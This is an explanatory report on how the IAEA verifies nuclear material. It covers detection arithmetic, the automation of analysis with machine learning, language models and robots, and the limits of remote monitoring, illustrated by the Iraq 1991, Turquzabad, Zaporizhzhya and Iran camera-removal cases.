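| Plutonium | Build a secret separation plant (18 months), remove spent fuel from the pond (1), separate 8 kg of plutonium (3) | 22 months | Near term |
| Enriched uranium | Develop centrifuges (48 months), build a secret plant (24), enrich the uranium (12) | 84 months | Long term |

The second route would also require mining and converting uranium, but the state could do this while developing the centrifuges, so it would add no time.

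The agency sets a detection goal for each route, higher for the short and sensitive ones, and a target for each step. If the steps are independent, a simple way to combine them is

chance of detecting the route = 1 − (1 − chance of detecting step 1) × (1 − chance of detecting step 2) × ...

Suppose the agency wants a 90 percent chance of detecting the plutonium route. If analysts at headquarters have a 30 percent chance of noticing the secret separation plant, inspectors need an 86 percent chance of noticing that fuel has left the pond. If better analysis raises the analysts' chance to 50 percent, inspectors need only 80 percent and can visit a little less often. Office work can therefore replace some fieldwork, but the gain is modest and depends on the analysts' chance of noticing the plant, which nobody can measure. If inspectors planned around 50 percent and the real figure were 10, the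 chance of detecting the route would be 82 percent, and the agency would not know it had missed its goal.

The estimated times matter just as much. If the state had already worked on centrifuges and could finish developing them in 12 months, the uranium route would take four years and become medium term. A government might well dispute an estimate that brings it more inspections. To make the estimates more consistent, the agency defined a model secret plant with standard processing times. Experts from the European Commission and 13 countries, including Russia and the United States, helped define it. New software supports and records the analysis. It can apply the same rules to every state, but people still have to judge what a country's engineers and factories could do.

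### What the software produces

The agency has kept a database of open-source information since the mid-1990s. In the early years, analysts searched the internet themselves, printed pages as PDFs and ran scripts to upload them (Skoeld, Courbon and Spence, *OSIS 2.0*, 2018). The version the agency launched in early 2018 collects and formats items automatically. Analysts still decide whether an item is relevant, how to classify it and who should see it.

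Keyword searches find only documents that contain the keyword, so they could miss an article that describes a centrifuge without naming it. Parada and colleagues report that the agency has built prototypes that rank new documents by predicted relevance and sort them by stage of the fuel cycle.

The IAEA reports that such tools have improved efficiency, but it does not seem to have published how many items it collects or how many analysts judge relevant. The only large figure reported is 400 million "digital objects", which ScheerPost's *The IAEA's MOSAIC Weapon* (2025) quotes from Bloomberg. That figure is a count of raw material and does not show how much of it was relevant.

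Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the system collects 100,000 items a month, of which 500 are relevant, and the filter passes 95 percent of the relevant items and 5 percent of the others. Analysts then receive 475 relevant items and 4,975 irrelevant ones. More than nine in ten of these are still irrelevant, but at a minute each, reading them takes about 91 hours, compared with 1,667 hours for the full collection.

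The filter also discards 25 relevant items. Losing one usually does less harm than missing a cask, because a second article or a trade record may reveal the same activity. But a filter trained on analysts' past choices will tend to discard the same kind of item every time.

The table lists the main tasks that the agency has partly automated or is trying to automate. For some of them, the agency has not published who checks the output, so those entries in the third column are inferences.

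| Task | What the software produces | Who checks it | What they can check it against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source collection | A list of items, ranked and sorted | Open-source analysts | Other sources and their knowledge of the state |
| Reading paper declarations | Entries for a database | Staff who process declarations | The paper |
| Material balances | A comparison of the missing amount with the expected measurement error | Statistical evaluators | Plant records and laboratory results |
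| Continuous monitoring | An alert about new information | Analysts for that state | The source of the alert |
| Comparing satellite images | Places that have changed | Image analysts | Other images, or a visit |
| Chatbot | Answers and draft text | The person who asked | Source documents, if the answer cites them |

Paper declarations are the easiest of these to automate, because anyone can compare the database entry with the page. Material balances are also well suited to software. If 6 kg of plutonium is unaccounted for and the standard error of the measurements is 2 kg, the gap is three standard errors. Measurement error alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, less than once in 300 balances. A computer does this calculation almost instantly, but a specialist then has to find out whether the cause is a faulty scale, a clerical mistake or theft.

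*The IAEA's Innovative Approach to Address the Challenges* (Schneeweiss, Stojadinovic and Baude, 2024) describes two further uses of machine learning. One compares particles from environmental samples with a worldwide database. The other generates realistic simulated accounting data, so outside researchers can develop statistical methods without seeing a state's confidential records.

Satellite images have become a much larger part of the work. The agency acquired 556 in 2017 and 1,768 in 2023, according to Parada and colleagues, and Xinhua's figure for 2025 is five times the 2017 total. Software can compare two images of a site and mark what has changed, but it can also mark changes caused by snow, shadows and ordinary building work, just as motion detection in a pond hall can pick up a cleaner's trolley.

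Even a clear image may not show what an activity is for. In 2026 the IAEA saw regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan, where Iran had stored enriched uranium, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. The agency also saw activity at two enrichment sites but could not determine its purpose without access.

By mid-2025 the department had introduced a large language model chatbot that runs offline on the agency's own computers, which keeps confidential data on site. The IAEA describes it as a tool for administrative support, so its introduction does not show that language models are already being used to evaluate states.

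To use a language model for this work, the agency would probably combine it with a search of its own library. This method, retrieval-augmented generation, finds passages related to a question and gives them to the model along with the question. The model can then cite the passages, so an analyst can check each claim against its source. But the analyst cannot tell from the answer whether the search missed a passage that would have changed it. The January 2025 workshop called this the problem of "Knowing When You Don't Know".

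In January 2026 the IAEA listed capabilities it wanted outside help with, including better reading of scanned documents, detection of changes in large volumes of data, and software that would alert analysts when a state's nuclear industry had changed enough to require a new path analysis. The agency also wants to process many languages on its secure network, which has no connection to the internet. Barletta, Zarimpas and Zarucki (2016) had named the variety of languages as one of the main obstacles to using open sources. Current language models translate well, so the remaining difficulty is largely running them securely and connecting them to the agency's data. The SGLake project is meant to bring that data together on one platform, and another project, SGAi, is meant to find further uses of AI.

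Faster analysis might also save inspection days indirectly, if it let the agency finish evaluating more states and move them to integrated safeguards sooner. Software could speed up these evaluations if a shortage of analysts is delaying them, but it won't help if the agency is waiting for a government to answer its questions.

### Why countries are harder to classify than casks

Thomas and colleagues trained their cask detector on about 1,900 labeled pictures. Nobody could assemble a comparable collection of secret nuclear programs, because only a handful have been confirmed, and those took place in different decades and followed different routes. A model trained on so few cases would probably learn coincidences, such as which region the countries were in. The examples of countries without secret programs are unreliable too, since some may have had one that nobody found.

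A language model doesn't need such a training set to reason about a country, because it can apply general knowledge of physics, industry and trade. It could plausibly suggest a connection that a human group had missed. But the same shortage of known cases would make its accuracy hard to test.

Unlike a cask, a government can also publish false information about itself. *Combating Nuclear Misinformation and Disinformation* warns that deliberate falsehoods could compromise the analysis of open sources, including scientific literature. Parada and colleagues add that a state could use AI to forge satellite images, either to hide its own activities or to incriminate a rival. Doctored images predate AI. A Swedish agency, for example, once edited aerial photographs to cover a government headquarters with trees and fields. If one planted story appears in ten newspapers, software that treats the ten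 articles as independent will greatly overstate the evidence.

The agency also receives information directly from governments, and some of its investigations of undeclared activities began with such tips. It checks them before using them. Parada and colleagues write that, depending on the material, this may involve technical data or just "google searches and common sense", a phrase they take from the memoir of Mohamed ElBaradei, a former director general. Some of the undeclared activities might have been discovered without tips, but these cases are a reason to doubt that the agency's own searches would find most secret programs.

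That doubt affects how much the agency can infer from finding nothing. Let *p* be the chance that a state has a secret program, as analysts judged it before the search, and *d* the chance that the search would have found signs of an existing program. If the search finds nothing, the chance becomes

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

Suppose *p* is 5 percent. If the search would have found a program 90 percent of the time, finding nothing reduces the chance that one exists to about 0.5 percent. If it would have found one only 10 percent of the time, the chance only falls to 4.5 percent.

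Automation therefore strengthens a clean result only to the extent that it raises *d*. Reading ten times as many articles about a country may raise *d* a lot where the press is free and companies publish their contracts, but barely at all where the government controls both. A person has to estimate how much *d* rises for each country, with very few past cases as a guide.

### Who approves the conclusion

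The state evaluation group writes the plan for verifying the state it evaluates. Several levels of senior managers and a departmental committee review the plan, and the head of the Department of Safeguards approves it. The group's evaluation also contributes to the yearly safeguards conclusion, which the director general reports to the Board of Governors in the Safeguards Implementation Report. The Board had the report for 2025 before it on 9 June 2026, according to the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna's *Agenda item 5(c)* (2026).

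The Board can report a state to the UN Security Council after an adverse finding, so governments have strong reasons to attack the evidence. After the director general's 2025 report on Iran, Iran accused the United States, Britain, France and Germany of using the agency against it, as a longtime member of the safeguards staff recounts in the blog post *Iran Response to IAEA Board Report* (2025).

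A state can respond to a photograph or a laboratory result by explaining what the building is for or asking for another measurement. It would have much more trouble responding to a model's estimate that the state was 70 percent likely to be hiding a program, unless the agency could list the facts behind the estimate. The other governments on the Board would need the same list before they voted.

Conclusions reached by people are also hard to examine, because the agency keeps its evaluations confidential and may be unable to reveal information that another government supplied. A language model that cited a document for every step of its argument might make a case that was easier to check than a committee's. But governments also care about who controls the system. The ScheerPost article, an opinion piece hostile to the agency, repeats an Iranian suspicion that software from the American company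 Palantir, part of the IAEA's MOSAIC platform, had helped Israel track Iranian scientists.

Grossi answered such charges in October 2025. According to Citizen Portal's *Grossi* (2025), an automated summary of a UN briefing, the director general denied that the agency blindly follows "some mysterious AI platform" and said that AI only filters and orders sources while people draw the conclusions. This is consistent with the 2025 workshop's position that AI cannot recommend conclusions. But when analysts have time to read only the top few thousand of 100,000 items, the ranking determines which ones they read. To defend a conclusion that relied on such a ranking, the agency would have to explain how it tested the ranking and what its analysts found in a random sample of the lowest-ranked items.

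## Which tasks still needed inspectors on the ground?

When analysts in Vienna find facts about a country that do not fit together, they can write to its government, but checking the answer usually means going to the site. Inspectors also keep visiting plants that already have cameras and sensors. They go for four reasons, and many tasks involve more than one of them:

- The task needs hands, for instance to wipe dust off a pipe.
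- The place has no installed equipment.
- Nobody foresaw the event, so nobody set up an instrument to record it.
- The finding needs someone with legal authority, whom the state has agreed to admit and whose questions it has to answer.

### Checking a building and its contents

Inspectors have to check a plant's design in person, because the IAEA needs the results before it can decide where to put its instruments. Before the plant opens, the state gives the agency the design, and inspectors walk through the building to compare it with the drawings. They look for anything the drawings leave out, such as an extra pipe or a second door, because material could leave that way without passing a camera. Inspectors have been checking Finland's encapsulation plant and Japan's plutonium fuel plant during construction, while they can still see pipes that concrete will later cover.

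How early inspectors can start depends on when a state must send design information. Under the current rule, it must do so as soon as it decides to build a facility. The older rule gave it until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Iran accepted the current rule in 2003 but no longer applies it. As a result, the IAEA has received no early design information on the reactors Iran has announced, according to the agency's report to its board, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

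Where inspectors do have drawings and access, a robot with a laser scanner could measure every room, and software could compare the measurements with the design. This method would probably find a misplaced wall more reliably than a person would. Someone would still have to ask what an unexpected pipe was for and decide whether to believe the answer.

Taking inventory is more repetitive and should be easier to automate. The agency already takes inventory of its own networked cameras and detectors remotely, since they transmit their identities over the data link. A fuel assembly sends no such signal, so someone has to look at it. Spent fuel under water gives off a faint blue glow called Cherenkov light, and inspectors standing above the pond use a viewing device to check that each assembly glows as real spent fuel should.

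In the year to June 2025, the IAEA authorized a partly autonomous machine for this job, the Robotized Cherenkov Viewing Device. The agency says it makes the check more accurate and reduces staff's radiation dose by shortening their time at the pond. It also works in covered ponds. Staff still have to bring it to the pond and deploy it. The time saved may not appear in the official figures, because a visit cut from six hours to three still counts as one person-day for each inspector.

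Seals also take up inspectors' time. *Artificial Intelligence, Machine Learning and Robotics to Support International Nuclear Safeguards* (Smartt, Dorawa and colleagues, 2024) describes the routine for metal seals. Plant staff escort the inspector to the store. The inspector finds each seal, checks its number and the container's against a paper list, looks for signs of tampering, and pulls on the wire to make sure it holds. A statistical procedure selects a few seals to remove and send to Vienna.

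The same researchers, at Sandia National Laboratories, are developing a digital assistant called INSPECTA to help with this work. It runs on a smartphone without a network connection, because inspectors may not have one inside a plant. The inspector starts it with a spoken command and points the camera at a seal. The app reads the two numbers and ticks them off the list. It can also take notes and answer questions from documents the inspector loaded beforehand.

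The team has paired the app with Spot, a commercial four-legged robot, which is meant to find a container, walk up to it, line up the camera on its arm and send the seal number to the phone. They have been testing these skills on 55-gallon drums. Neither the app nor the robot can yet do a full seal check, because reading the number does not show that the wire is intact. The team is working on the robot's ability to grip a seal. Shoman, Williams and colleagues (2024) write in *Machine learning at the edge to improve in-field safeguards inspections* that INSPECTA has worked at laboratory scale. Smartt and colleagues say they intend it to complement inspectors, not replace them.

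Both tools shorten a visit, but the agency can cancel the visit only if no task on the inspectors' list needs a person. Suppose a visit involves five tasks, and machines could handle each without an inspector 80 percent of the time. If the tasks are independent, machines could handle all five on only 33 percent of visits (0.8⁵). At 95 percent per task, the figure rises to 77 percent. Most of the savings in travel would therefore come only after machines had become reliable at nearly every task on the list.

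### Samples and short-notice visits

To take an environmental sample, an inspector wipes surfaces with a clean cloth and seals the cloth in a bag. The agency's laboratory in Austria, or another in its network, then searches the dust for uranium or plutonium particles. A robot could do the wiping, but choosing the surfaces takes more thought. An owner who expects a visit will clean the floor and the benches, so the inspector has to think of places the cleaners might have missed.

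The particles can last for many years. In 2024 the IAEA took samples at three places in Syria linked to a secret reactor that Israel had destroyed in 2007. One still had a significant number of processed uranium particles, according to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria*. But a particle does not show how much material there was or where it went. Laboratories are still developing ways to date particles, which would help the agency tell an old program from a current one.

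The agency can make some measurements on site. At enrichment plants, for example, it can analyze uranium samples without the delay of shipping them to a laboratory, but an inspector still has to go to the plant.

Sampling is especially useful during complementary access, the short-notice visits that the Additional Protocol allows. The agency uses these visits partly to look for undeclared steps toward making a nuclear weapon. It has no cameras or seals at most of these places because it has no reason to install them in a warehouse or workshop until something draws its attention there.

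### Iraq, 1991

Before the Gulf War, the IAEA inspected Iraq's Tuwaitha research center twice a year. Thorne (1992), a former member of the agency's Iraq team, writes in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that the declared facilities took up little more than a quarter of the site. In a transcript published by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, someone who helped prepare the 1991 missions recalls that escorts had taken the routine inspectors to only two or three facilities. Earth banks 30 to 40 metres high kept them from seeing what lay behind.

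Elsewhere, Iraq was running a program that employed an estimated 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. Davis and Kay write in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that one of the program's enrichment factories had put the country 18 to 30 months away from having enough material for a bomb.

Better monitoring of declared material would have addressed part of the danger in Iraq. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* recounts that Iraq later admitted planning to divert its safeguarded highly enriched uranium after the routine inspection of November 1990. It expected to turn the uranium into bomb parts by April 1991. With inspections six months apart, it might have finished before the inspectors returned. A camera with a data link could have revealed the removal within days, but it would not have shown the secret factories.

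On 3 April 1991, after Iraq's defeat, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare all its weapons-usable nuclear material and told the IAEA to inspect. A 35-member team arrived on 14 May. It located most of the safeguarded material, including highly enriched fuel that Iraq had buried in farmland during the bombing. At Tarmiya, a site Iraq described as a transformer factory, the inspectors noticed that the electricity supply was far too large for that use, and they photographed the buildings.

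American veterans of the Manhattan Project studied these photographs. They had worked on calutrons, which use large magnets to separate uranium isotopes. Other intelligence now suggested that Iraq had built some calutrons, and reconnaissance pictures also showed that Iraq had dug up large disc-shaped objects as soon as the first team left.

In June, a second team went looking for the discs, which were calutron magnets. Guards at a military camp turned the team away, and when Iraq let the team in three days later, the equipment was gone. Three days after that, inspectors arrived unannounced at another camp. While colleagues argued at the gate, two of them climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit. Two others drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles carrying the equipment.

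On 7 July, Iraq declared three enrichment methods. It also revealed nearly 400 tonnes of previously unreported natural uranium, about 40 significant quantities. In September, another team found documents in Baghdad describing work on an implosion bomb. The inspectors refused to hand the documents back, so Iraqi officials kept the team in a parking lot for days.

All four reasons for sending people applied in Iraq. The sites had no instruments, nobody had foreseen a revival of calutrons, and inspectors had to measure material and seize documents. The Security Council was also prepared to back their right of entry, support that ordinary inspectors don't have. In *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, Kelley (2023), who took part in the Iraq inspections, describes the UN's effort as quasi-military and says the IAEA needed a lot of outside expertise on weapons and centrifuges.

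The discovery led to the IAEA's reform effort, Programme 93+2, and through it to the Additional Protocol, which changed the rules for other states. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that the earlier system, which focused on declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Baker knows of no major failure where a state had both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol. This record is encouraging, but it cannot include programs that nobody has discovered.

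### The warehouse at Turquzabad

Iran began applying the Additional Protocol provisionally in January 2016. For more than two and a half years, the IAEA could have asked to visit an open-air warehouse in Tehran's Turquzabad district, but it apparently had no reason to. Then, on 27 September 2018, Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu told the UN General Assembly that Iran was hiding nuclear equipment and material there. Iran said the site was a carpet-cleaning factory, according to *Revealed* by Albright, Heinonen and colleagues.

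The agency responded that it did not take such information at face value and sent inspectors "only when needed", as The Algemeiner's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Inspects Iran ‘Warehouse’ Netanyahu Pointed to* (2019) reports. It did, however, study commercial satellite images. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) gives the sequence of events:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
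| July–August 2018 | Satellite images show people removing items from the site |
| From early November 2018 | Images show scraping and landscaping |
| January 2019 | The agency asks Iran about the site, and Iran denies any undeclared material or activity |
| February 2019 | The agency asks about containers, then visits and takes samples |
| September 2020 | The agency tells Iran that further analysis has found additional types of uranium particle |

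The first analysis found particles of processed natural uranium, probably from a conversion plant, which turns uranium ore concentrate into other chemical forms. Later work also found low-enriched and slightly depleted uranium. The inspectors arrived five months after Netanyahu's speech, when the ground had already been scraped, but they still found evidence that satellites could not have provided.

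The agency then traced some of the containers to Varamin, where it believes Iran ran an undeclared pilot plant for uranium conversion until 2003. In January 2020, it asked to visit Varamin and a former explosives test site called Marivan. Iran refused and let inspectors in only after a joint statement that August. They found processed uranium at both sites. At another location, Lavisan-Shian, Iran had cleared and leveled the ground so thoroughly in 2003 and 2004 that the agency saw no point in going back.

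On 12 June 2025 the agency's Board of Governors found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. The board's resolution, also titled *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), notes the agency's conclusion that Iran had kept unknown nuclear material, heavily contaminated equipment or both at Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018. Nobody outside Iran seems to know where the material or equipment went. Iran denies any nuclear activity or storage at the site and has suggested that saboteurs planted the particles found there. The agency says Iran offered no evidence for this.

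Outside information, satellite images and samples each contributed something different. According to Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), in *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, the images showed containers coming and going at a yard in Tehran from 2010. But a container in a yard is unremarkable until analysts have a reason to look at it. Better software might have picked out the site earlier, though it would have had to distinguish it from thousands of other container yards.

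### Getting an answer

A positive sample usually starts a long argument. At Marivan, Iran said that one area had supported a mine until 1994 and then been abandoned until 2018, but satellite images contradicted this. The agency also consulted the country whose organization had managed the mine, which replied that Iran's information did not indicate any link between that work and the uranium particles. Iran later said that the agency's photographs of bunkers at the site were fabricated, although inspectors had seen the site themselves and the photographs matched what they saw.

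In 2023 Iran gave a possible explanation for the depleted uranium at Marivan. The IAEA stopped treating the matter as outstanding but did not change its view that Iran had carried out undeclared nuclear-related work there. Closing a question this way is partly a diplomatic decision, because the agency has to judge whether further questions are likely to achieve anything.

Disputes over declared material can take just as long. In March 2022, inspectors verified uranium that Iran was dissolving at a conversion plant, and the quantity did not match Iran's declaration. Iran corrected its accounts almost two years later. The correction then implied that waste from an older laboratory had contained less uranium than Iran had declared in 2003 and 2004, which left the agency with a new discrepancy about experiments from the 1990s. Software could have calculated both discrepancies immediately, but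 the agency still needed Iran's records and explanations to account for them.

### What better machines could take over

The table gives a rough judgment for each task.

| Task | Main reasons a person goes | What better machines could do |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a building's design | No equipment yet; unforeseen changes | Measure rooms and compare them with drawings |
| Taking inventory | Hands | Identify, count and measure items |
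| Taking swipe samples | Hands; often no equipment on site | Wipe surfaces and suggest where to wipe |
| Complementary access | No equipment; legal authority | Record the site and interpret what is there |
| Resolving inconsistencies | Unforeseen events; legal authority | Find contradictions and draft questions |

The need for manual work is the easiest of the four reasons to remove. Robots that already exist or soon will could count drums and wipe benches, though each would need testing in real plants. If the agency left a robot in a plant permanently, it would also have to protect the robot from tampering, as it does its cameras.

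Robots could also partly make up for missing equipment at a site, because inspectors can carry them in. The inspectors still have to get there, and a government may be more nervous about a machine that records everything in three dimensions than about a person taking notes.

Better models could help a lot with unforeseen events. At Tarmiya, the inspectors noticed the strange electricity supply, but specialists who had never been there helped work out what it meant. A capable model on an inspector's phone might now suggest calutrons as the explanation within minutes. But a person or robot would still have to photograph the right things, and the inspectors in Iraq chose what to photograph without knowing what they were looking for.

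Technology helps least with the legal authority to inspect. A state accepts inspectors individually and may withdraw its acceptance, as Iran did with several experienced inspectors in September 2023. The IAEA said this seriously affected its work, particularly at enrichment plants. States could agree to admit robots, but a government that would turn away an inspector has no reason to let in a robot.

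### Access beyond declared sites

Governments are still arguing about how far inspectors' right of entry should reach. A November 2026 Reuters report, carried by The Jerusalem Post as *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*, described a safeguards text that accompanies a planned nuclear cooperation deal between the United States and Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia has a comprehensive safeguards agreement but no Additional Protocol. The text would let inspectors go anywhere on a "covered site" with two hours' notice if they were already on such a site, and 24 hours' notice otherwise. The notice periods match those in the Additional Protocol, but access would stop at the boundary of the declared sites. Enrichment and reprocessing could take place only inside that boundary.

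Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, called the outcome "very satisfactory" for this agreement but acknowledged that an Additional Protocol provides more access. Reuters notes that Grossi is running for UN secretary-general and needs the United States at least not to oppose him. The IAEA's board has not yet approved the safeguards text, and American lawmakers have not yet approved the deal.

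The proposed access could have let inspectors see the other three quarters of Tuwaitha, provided the whole compound counted as a covered site, but it would not have taken them to Tarmiya or the warehouse at Turquzabad. It would allow short-notice visits only to places where the agency can also install cameras and sensors.

Existing safeguards agreements in theory let the agency demand a special inspection anywhere else in Saudi Arabia. Kelley argues that the agency has hardly ever used this power, because a demand could set off a major crisis, and has in effect forfeited it as a result. The minor exceptions were Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993. The agency prefers informal "transparency visits", which need the state's consent and which both sides can describe as voluntary.

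## What happens to automated monitoring when access is cut off?

A government that can turn inspectors away can also have their cameras removed, and a war or an epidemic can keep out both inspectors and technicians. How much the IAEA then loses depends mainly on whether its equipment keeps recording and how soon people can return. Those conditions differed greatly across three recent interruptions at a Ukrainian power plant, during the Covid-19 pandemic and in Iran.

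### A broken link at Zaporizhzhya

Russian forces took control of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhya nuclear power plant early in the 2022 invasion, while its Ukrainian staff kept running it. On 30 May 2022, the IAEA stopped receiving data from its equipment there. Transmission resumed on 12 June, and Modern Power Systems reported that the agency was downloading the images its cameras had recorded during the outage so that inspectors could check for gaps. The agency had continued to receive data from Ukraine's three other operating plants and from Chornobyl.

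Such equipment can store data for months, so the thirteen-day failure delayed the review without destroying the record. The delay was also well within the three months the agency allows for detecting a diversion of spent fuel. But if a camera had broken down on 31 May, there would have been no later images to download.

Inspectors still needed to visit the plant even with a complete set of images. Rafael Grossi said they had to go as soon as possible to verify nuclear material, and that remote data was "not a substitute for the physical presence of IAEA inspectors". Cameras can show that nobody has disturbed the fuel since the last measurement, but they do not measure it again.

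### The pandemic

Covid-19 delayed IAEA staff but mostly didn't affect the equipment, so the agency could still receive data from the roughly 140 facilities that had a remote link.

Inspectors still had to travel. Quarantine added 2,136 field days in 2021, about 15 percent of a normal year's total and nearly eight days per inspector. The agency probably would not have accepted this if data links could have replaced the visits. But a link that does replace a visit saves far more time when inspectors must quarantine, because two weeks of quarantine turn a two-day inspection into a 16-day one.

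### Iran: recordings the agency could not see

In 2015 Iran and six powers agreed on a nuclear deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA). It limited Iran's uranium enrichment and gave the IAEA more monitoring rights than an ordinary safeguards agreement does. Cameras recorded the workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and inspectors could enter the enrichment plants daily. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the deal's limits the following year. On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped the extra monitoring.

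Two days earlier, the agency had negotiated a stopgap under which its equipment would keep recording for up to three months. The recordings would stay in Iran under seal, and the agency would see them only if Iran returned to the deal. In May the two sides extended the stopgap by a month. After that, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021), Iran did not reply when the agency asked whether the arrangement would continue. The agency had only informal indications that the cameras were still running.

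Under the agency's standard practice, equipment that does not regularly transmit data to Vienna must be serviced at least every three months. In Iran, that period ran out around 24 August 2021. Iran later let technicians service the equipment every three months, so most of the cameras kept recording.

The exception was a workshop at Karaj that made centrifuge rotor tubes and bellows. After an incident there on 23 June 2021, Iran took down all four of the agency's cameras. When inspectors saw them in September, one camera was in pieces, one had severe damage and two looked intact. The inspectors sealed the storage media from three of the cameras without examining the contents. The fourth camera's storage medium and recording unit were missing.

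When the memory from an IAEA camera went missing, Grossi said it was "very strange that it disappears", Business Recorder reported. An Iranian official replied that the attack had destroyed the memory, according to Press TV's *Iran official says IAEA camera memory destroyed in June attack* (2021). The agency had no recording that could show what had happened to it.

The IAEA (2021) told Iran in September that it was essential to replace the cameras before the workshop resumed production. Iran allowed this only in December. By then nobody outside Iran could be certain that the workshop had stood idle for the preceding five and a half months. The new cameras worked normally but could not show what had happened before they were installed.

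### Three to four weeks

On 8 June 2022 Iran asked the agency to remove all the equipment it had installed under the deal. Within three days inspectors had taken down 27 cameras, the enrichment monitor at Natanz and a flow meter at a heavy water plant, and put them in storage under seal. The request did not cover about 40 other cameras, which were part of Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*. Inspectors continued to visit the enrichment plants and measure the declared uranium. But the agency could no longer monitor the production of centrifuges, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate, the material from which enrichment programs start.

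The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022), issued on 9 June, said the agency might still be able to check whether Iran's declarations were consistent if the old recordings stayed under seal and the equipment was back within three to four weeks. After that, the agency would need much stricter measures.

A simple calculation shows why a short gap is tolerable and a long one is not:

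largest possible hidden output = daily capacity of the workshop × days without a camera

The agency can accept a small uncertainty if what Iran might have hidden would be of little use. Suppose a workshop can make the parts for five centrifuges a day. In four weeks it could make enough for 140 centrifuges, too few to fill one of the 166-machine cascades (groups of connected centrifuges) of an advanced type that Iran was running at its Fordow plant. In twelve weeks it could supply two and a half such cascades, and in three years about 33.

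Twelve weeks after the removal, the equipment was still in storage. In the September edition of *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022), the agency said that Iran would have to hand over all its records for the period and that inspectors would have to confirm they were consistent. The agency would also need extra access and would have to check whether the sealed recordings were complete and accurate. Even if all of this went well, it expected "considerable challenges" in confirming Iran's stock of centrifuges. Later that year, the IAEA (2022) added that the uncertainty would grow as long as the situation lasted.

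### The bombing and the partial return

In June 2025 the agency estimated that Iran's declared uranium included 440.9 kg enriched to 60 percent, a short technical step from weapons grade. It had verified 432.9 kg of this. Grossi has said that such a stock could be enough for up to ten bombs.

On 12 June 2025, the day the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit the plant on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The agency had withdrawn all its inspectors by the end of June. On 2 July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

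Inspectors returned in stages, but never to the bombed sites. They visited the Bushehr power plant in August, and on 9 September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on how to resume work. By Iran's count, included in the IAEA's November 2025 report, the agency had carried out 11 inspections since the end of August. They took place at Bushehr and at undamaged facilities in Tehran. Before the war there had been hundreds a year, according to Rauf's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* (2025).

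This partial return did not last. On 20 November 2025 the board asked for regular reports on Iran's uranium and centrifuges, and on the same day Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the agency stopped its verification work there. It returned to Bushehr in June. For the other sites it had little more than commercial satellite images. At the Natanz enrichment plant, for instance, these showed damage to the entrance buildings but not what lay underground.

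The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (4 June 2026) states that the agency cannot provide any information on the current size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium or of its centrifuge inventory.

In a confidential report of 13 November, the agency said it was "increasingly concerned" about the Isfahan plant, whose exact location it still did not know, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the United States was threatening to attack, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The agency is supposed to verify highly enriched uranium every month, but by then it had been unable to do so for 17 months.

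### Rebuilding the record

*Reconstructing Iran's Nuclear Baseline* (Schiff 2026) treats the loss of the uranium and the loss of the centrifuge record as separate problems that need different solutions. They differ mainly in what the agency knew beforehand.

The IAEA has a good starting point for accounting for Iran's uranium. Rauf, a former IAEA official, writes that the agency's records from just before the attacks include a count of the tagged storage cylinders, sorted by quantity and enrichment. If Iran presented every cylinder, inspectors could check the tags, measure the contents and close most of the gap in knowledge left by the loss of access.

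The bombing makes a full count unlikely. Some uranium may be under rubble or scattered as dust, and anyone searching for it would face unexploded bombs and toxic chemicals. The agency would then be left with a remainder:

missing uranium = 440.9 kg − uranium recovered

If inspectors recovered 400 kg, the remaining 41 kg would be roughly one bomb's worth by Grossi's estimate. Iran could say the strikes had destroyed it, and the agency might be unable to disprove that. Moving the material would not have been hard. Rauf estimates that the whole stock enriched to 60 percent would fit in as few as 16 cylinders, each about a meter long and 12 cm across. Analysts have pointed to satellite images of convoys carrying blue barrels from Isfahan in June 2025, but Schiff notes that such images cannot show what was inside.

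The agency has no comparable list for centrifuges. In the months before the attacks it verified more than 20,000 installed in Iran's enrichment plants, but it does not know how many Iran had made since February 2021. Counting the centrifuges Iran presents would therefore give only a minimum. Schiff cites an estimate by Iran Watch, a project that tracks Iran's weapons programs. If Iran made 10 percent more centrifuges than it installed at declared sites up to May 2025, it would have more than 1,300 unaccounted for, enough for a small secret plant.

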